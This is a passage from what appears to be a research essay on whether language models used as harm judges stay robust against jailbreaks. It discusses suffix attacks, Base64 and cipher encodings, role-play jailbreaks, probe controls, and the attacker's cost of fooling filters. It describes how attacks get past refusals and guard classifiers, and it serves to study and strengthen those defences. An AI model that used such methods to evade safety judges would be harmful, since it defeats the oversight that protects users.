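| Judge a paraphrase of the attack prompt | "Harmless" | Often "harmful" | Often "harmful" |
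| Explain what the prompt asks for and what could result | Accurate, but mentions no harm | Describes an innocent request | Describes the harm |
| Look for a harm signal in the hidden states | Absent | Absent | Present |

The simplest way to test whether a model knows that a request is harmful is to have it judge the request without the attack. Brown and colleagues' results already rule out missing knowledge for nearly all their prompts. Their attacks added a suffix but left the harmful request readable, so the suffix must have either kept the model from recognizing the harm or changed its verdict in some other way.

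Paraphrasing the attack prompt tests whether the false verdict depends on exact wording. If the model flags a reworded prompt with the same meaning, the original wording was probably responsible. But the paraphrase may have made the harm easier to detect, so the new verdict doesn't show that the model had detected it before. If the prompt contains a meaningless suffix, a paraphrase will probably drop it, and the model will just be judging the plain request again.

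In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded more often when a defence paraphrased the prompts than when there was no defence. The researchers sampled only one response per prompt, so the increase may be partly chance, and they measured compliance instead of a judge's verdict. Still, a tester should have people check that each paraphrase keeps its meaning, and should paraphrase harmless prompts as well.

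Asking a model for its reasons comes closer to showing whether it missed the harm or the attack manipulated its verdict. Suppose the model describes a text as a request for a way into someone else's bank account, notes that the owner could lose money, and then calls the text harmless. The verdict doesn't follow from the model's own description, so the attack probably affected the verdict itself. If the model instead describes the text as a question about online banking, it probably missed the harm.

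A new question creates a difficulty because it changes the input. An attacker tunes a suffix against a particular question, and the suffix may stop working when the tester asks another one. An accurate explanation would then show that the model can detect the harm under the new question, but not that it detected it under the original one. To reduce this problem, a tester could keep the original question, let the model give its false verdict, and only then ask for reasons. However, the model may make up reasons that fit the verdict.

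*Behind Harmful Compliance* includes a related experiment on models that had lost their refusals through further training. The researchers told each model to reflect on safety standards before answering harmful requests and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

| Model and training | Kept its harm judgments? | Score without reflection | Score with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | Yes | 5.0 | 1.0 |
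| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised fine-tuning | Mostly lost | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | Yes | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | Mostly lost | 4.9 | 2.5 |

The paper concludes that reflection works on models that still recognize violations and has little effect on those that don't. The Qwen results fit this, but the Llama results don't. The Llama model that had mostly stopped recognizing violations improved by 2.4 points, slightly more than the one that still recognized them. So a safer answer after reflection doesn't reliably show that the model could already recognize the harm, since the instruction to reflect may only make the model more cautious.

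### Looking inside the model

A researcher can read a model's hidden states while it produces its false verdict, so they could provide evidence without asking the model another question. But probes can also mislead, as Zhang and colleagues found when they tested two guard models on 19 ways of encoding a request. They trained a probe on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then applied it to the encoded versions without retraining. A probe trained on encoded prompts might have learned any difference between the harmful and harmless sets, even if the guard hadn't decoded them.

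A standard significance test suggested that the probe could detect harmful content under most of the encodings. The researchers then added controls one at a time. The table shows how many encodings still seemed to give a usable measurement.

| Controls applied | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard significance test | 17 | 12 |
| Account for prompt length | 6 | 7 |
| Also require a better result than on encodings the base model cannot decode | 4 | 4 |
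| Also test on requests the probe has not seen | 3 | 4 |

The harmful and harmless prompts differed in length, and encoding them preserved the difference, so the probe could use length to tell them apart. It could also recognize requests from its training set. On one encoding, its score fell from 0.985 to 0.845 when it had to classify new requests (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The most dramatic early result, which looked like strong evidence that Llama Guard recognized harmful requests but let them through, was an error. A probe of Llama Guard flagged harm in 77 of 100 prompts written in a simple letter-shifting cipher, while the guard blocked none of them. But the model from which developers built Llama Guard could not decode the cipher at all, so the probe was almost certainly responding to something other than the harm.

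A study of joint attacks would need similar controls, along with harmless requests that carry the same suffix. It would also need to test whether the model could have used the harmfulness signal. Researchers could strengthen the signal while the model gives its false verdict and see whether the answer changes to "harmful", much as Zhao and colleagues did with requests that carried no attack. They would have to do the same with harmless prompts, because strengthening the signal enough might make a model call anything harmful.

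### From recognition to defence

The defence argument does not depend on whether a model really knows anything. A judge is useful if its verdicts are accurate, whatever produces them. Its premises are roughly these:

1. The model recognizes harm in jailbreaks that get past its refusals.
2. A system can block whatever the model recognizes as harmful.
3. Recognition stays accurate once attackers have a reason to defeat it.
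4. Therefore, the model's verdict can block what refusal lets through.

Researchers usually argue for the first two premises and leave the one about attackers unstated. Xin and colleagues, for example, call jailbreak detectors "an effective defense against these threats". Brown and colleagues are an exception, because they attacked their own judge.

The unstated premise is the one that joint attacks threaten, because attackers gain something by fooling a judge once a company installs it. Suppose that a share q of the jailbreaks that get past refusal also target the judge. If the judge misses a share c₀ of the ordinary ones and c₁ of the adaptive ones, its overall miss rate is

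(1 − q) × c₀ + q × c₁

When Vicuna judged its own requests, it missed none of the jailbreaks that didn't target the judge (c₀ = 0) and about 70% of those that targeted it with the weighted-sum attack (c₁ ≈ 0.70). The overall miss rate would be about 7% if one jailbreak in ten targeted the judge, and about 35% if half did. The share that target the judge is unlikely to stay fixed, because people can copy a successful attack without knowing how to build one.

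Attackers can use a model's ability to recognize harm. In one of Wei and colleagues' attacks, GPT-4 picked out the sensitive phrases in a harmful request, and the attack then disguised them. The attack got harmful answers to 34% of requests from GPT-4 and 59% from Claude v1.3. It targeted refusal, but a model that can identify which words make a text look harmful could also help someone hide the harm from a judge.

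### Judges that are less capable than the target

Wei and colleagues argue that defenders may need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. Otherwise attackers can use abilities that the model has and the safety mechanism lacks. Their example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot recognize a harmful request written in it.

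*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, assuming a certain cryptographic puzzle is secure, there are harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast prompt filter can reliably distinguish from ordinary ones. The theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where t is the time the model takes to produce each token and ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. Roughly, the prompt hides the request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

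The theorem shows that a suitable model exists, not that every deployed model would solve such puzzles. But Zhang and colleagues describe later work that started from an impossibility result of this kind and produced prompts that the target could decipher and a limited filter could not. Those prompts defeated four production systems and fourteen open-weight guards. In such cases the guard fails to detect the harm, so better training on verdicts would not help.

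A model that judges its own prompts is by definition as capable as the target, and if it also does as much computation, the theorem does not apply to it. But Vicuna and Llama 2 both failed to flag as harmful prompts that made them comply. Equal capability is therefore not enough to make a judge robust, though it may be necessary, as Wei and colleagues suggest.

### What it costs to fool a judge

A judge can be worth using even if attackers can fool it. If it makes attacks slower, more expensive or less reliable, some attackers will give up and others will succeed less often. Brown and colleagues note that fooling their judge "requires training a separate adversarial suffix". Xin and colleagues write that the attacks that evade detection do so "at the cost of reduced overall attack performance".

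Xin and colleagues' experiment with TAP, described earlier, gives a rough idea of how much more searching an attacker must do to get past a filter. If their average number of search rounds includes failed searches, dividing it by the success rate gives the rounds needed for each success. That is about 2 rounds without a filter, about 7 with OpenAI's filter, and about 4 when the researchers adapted TAP to that filter.

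The filter therefore roughly doubled the effort needed by an attacker who adapted to it, though it appeared to more than triple that effort in the test with ordinary TAP. The loss in performance was also small, since the adapted attack still succeeded on 88% of requests. The larger trade-off that Xin and colleagues describe comes from comparing existing jailbreaks, which no one had tuned to evade the filters.

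Much depends on how often the attacker has to pay. If finding an attack costs F and each use costs k, the average cost over n harmful requests is

F/n + k

TAP searches again for every request, so the work per request does not fall with use. Brown and colleagues' suffixes work on many requests, so F/n becomes small as an attacker reuses one, and someone who copies a published suffix skips the work of finding it. A company can force attackers to search again by replacing or retraining its judge. This doesn't work for an open-weight model that judges itself, because attackers can keep the old copy.

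The reply that a judge makes attacks harder is a good reason to use one, but it is weaker than the original conclusion that the judge blocks what refusal lets through. Only adaptive tests can show how much harder attacks become. Almost any additional obstacle makes them somewhat harder, including a filter that checks for improbable text and doesn't assess harm. To credit recognition in particular, a tester would have to show that a harm judge increases the effort an attack takes more than such a filter does at the same false alarm rate.

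### Will more capable models be harder to fool?

The capability argument is about future models. No paper discussed here states it in full, but *Jailbroken* argues against a close relative, the idea that "scaling alone can resolve these safety failure modes". As a reconstruction:

1. As models become more capable, they recognize harm more accurately.
2. Accuracy on ordinary prompts predicts accuracy on prompts chosen to cause errors.
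3. Therefore, harm judgments will become more robust as models become more capable.

Some evidence supports the claim that recognition improves. *Safetywashing* (2024) analysed dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and training compute. The trend is weaker for disguised requests, since newer or larger models rarely caught more jailbreaks than older or smaller ones in tests by Waibl and colleagues.

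Joint attacks threaten the inference from ordinary accuracy to robustness. Accuracy measures how often a judge is right on ordinary prompts, whereas robustness depends on how easily an attacker can find its errors. A judge that misses 1% of ordinary harmful prompts can be easier to attack than one that misses 5%, if a search needs only 100 attempts to fool the first and 1,000 to fool the second. Good results in ordinary tests have misled researchers before, as with the 12 defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke.

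Wei and colleagues' results show that capability can help against one attack and hurt against another. The table gives the percentage of 32 harmful requests that each model answered. AIM is a popular role-play jailbreak, and the hostile system prompt tells the model to play an evil character.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | 97 | 75 |
| Hostile system prompt | 88 | 53 |
| Base64 encoding | 3 | 34 |
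| Best of 28 attacks for each request | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4 resisted the role-play attacks better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. But GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand the Base64 requests, while GPT-4 could and answered a third of them. Wei and colleagues expected each new ability to give attackers more options. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) revisits this diagnosis using compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist individually.

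These results concern refusal, and a new ability may affect a judge differently. Learning to read Base64 exposes a target to harmful requests in Base64, but it also lets a judge recognize them. When a model judges itself, the target and the judge gain the ability together. Greater capability should therefore reduce the errors that come from failing to read a prompt. Whether it would also reduce manipulated verdicts is less clear, because Vicuna and Llama 2 could already read the requests used in the joint attacks.

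### Training a judge to resist attacks

The best reply to these doubts is that developers can train judges on attacks. The main example is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, trained guards that people spent thousands of hours trying to defeat, with few serious successes. If training made them robust, though, their robustness did not simply follow from capability.

Training on known attacks may also fail to generalize to new ones. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. None of the role-play attacks worked on it, but combinations of other techniques succeeded on up to 84% of requests. For every request, at least one attack worked. Claude also refused a harmless request placed in the same role-plays, so it had probably learned to reject the format as well as the harm. This evidence, too, concerns refusal, but a judge could also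 learn to flag the format.

Brown and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2, which Meta fine-tuned from Llama 3 to detect unsafe text, missed more of the attacked exchanges than Llama 3 itself did. They suggest that the fine-tuning made it worse at classifying unnatural text. However, Llama 3 also flagged every harmless request with a tuned suffix, while Llama Guard 2 flagged 88%, so Llama 3's apparent advantage may partly reflect a greater tendency to flag text with suffixes.

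A more capable model may need fewer examples of attacks to learn what they have in common. If so, the capability argument would hold for judges trained against attacks. Researchers could test this by giving models of different capability the same training, setting their judges to the same false alarm rate, and attacking each with equal effort. They should also test attackers who use stronger models, because Wei and colleagues expect people to use models to generate attacks on the models' own safety mechanisms. If attackers improve as quickly as judges do, better recognition may not lower the joint success rate.
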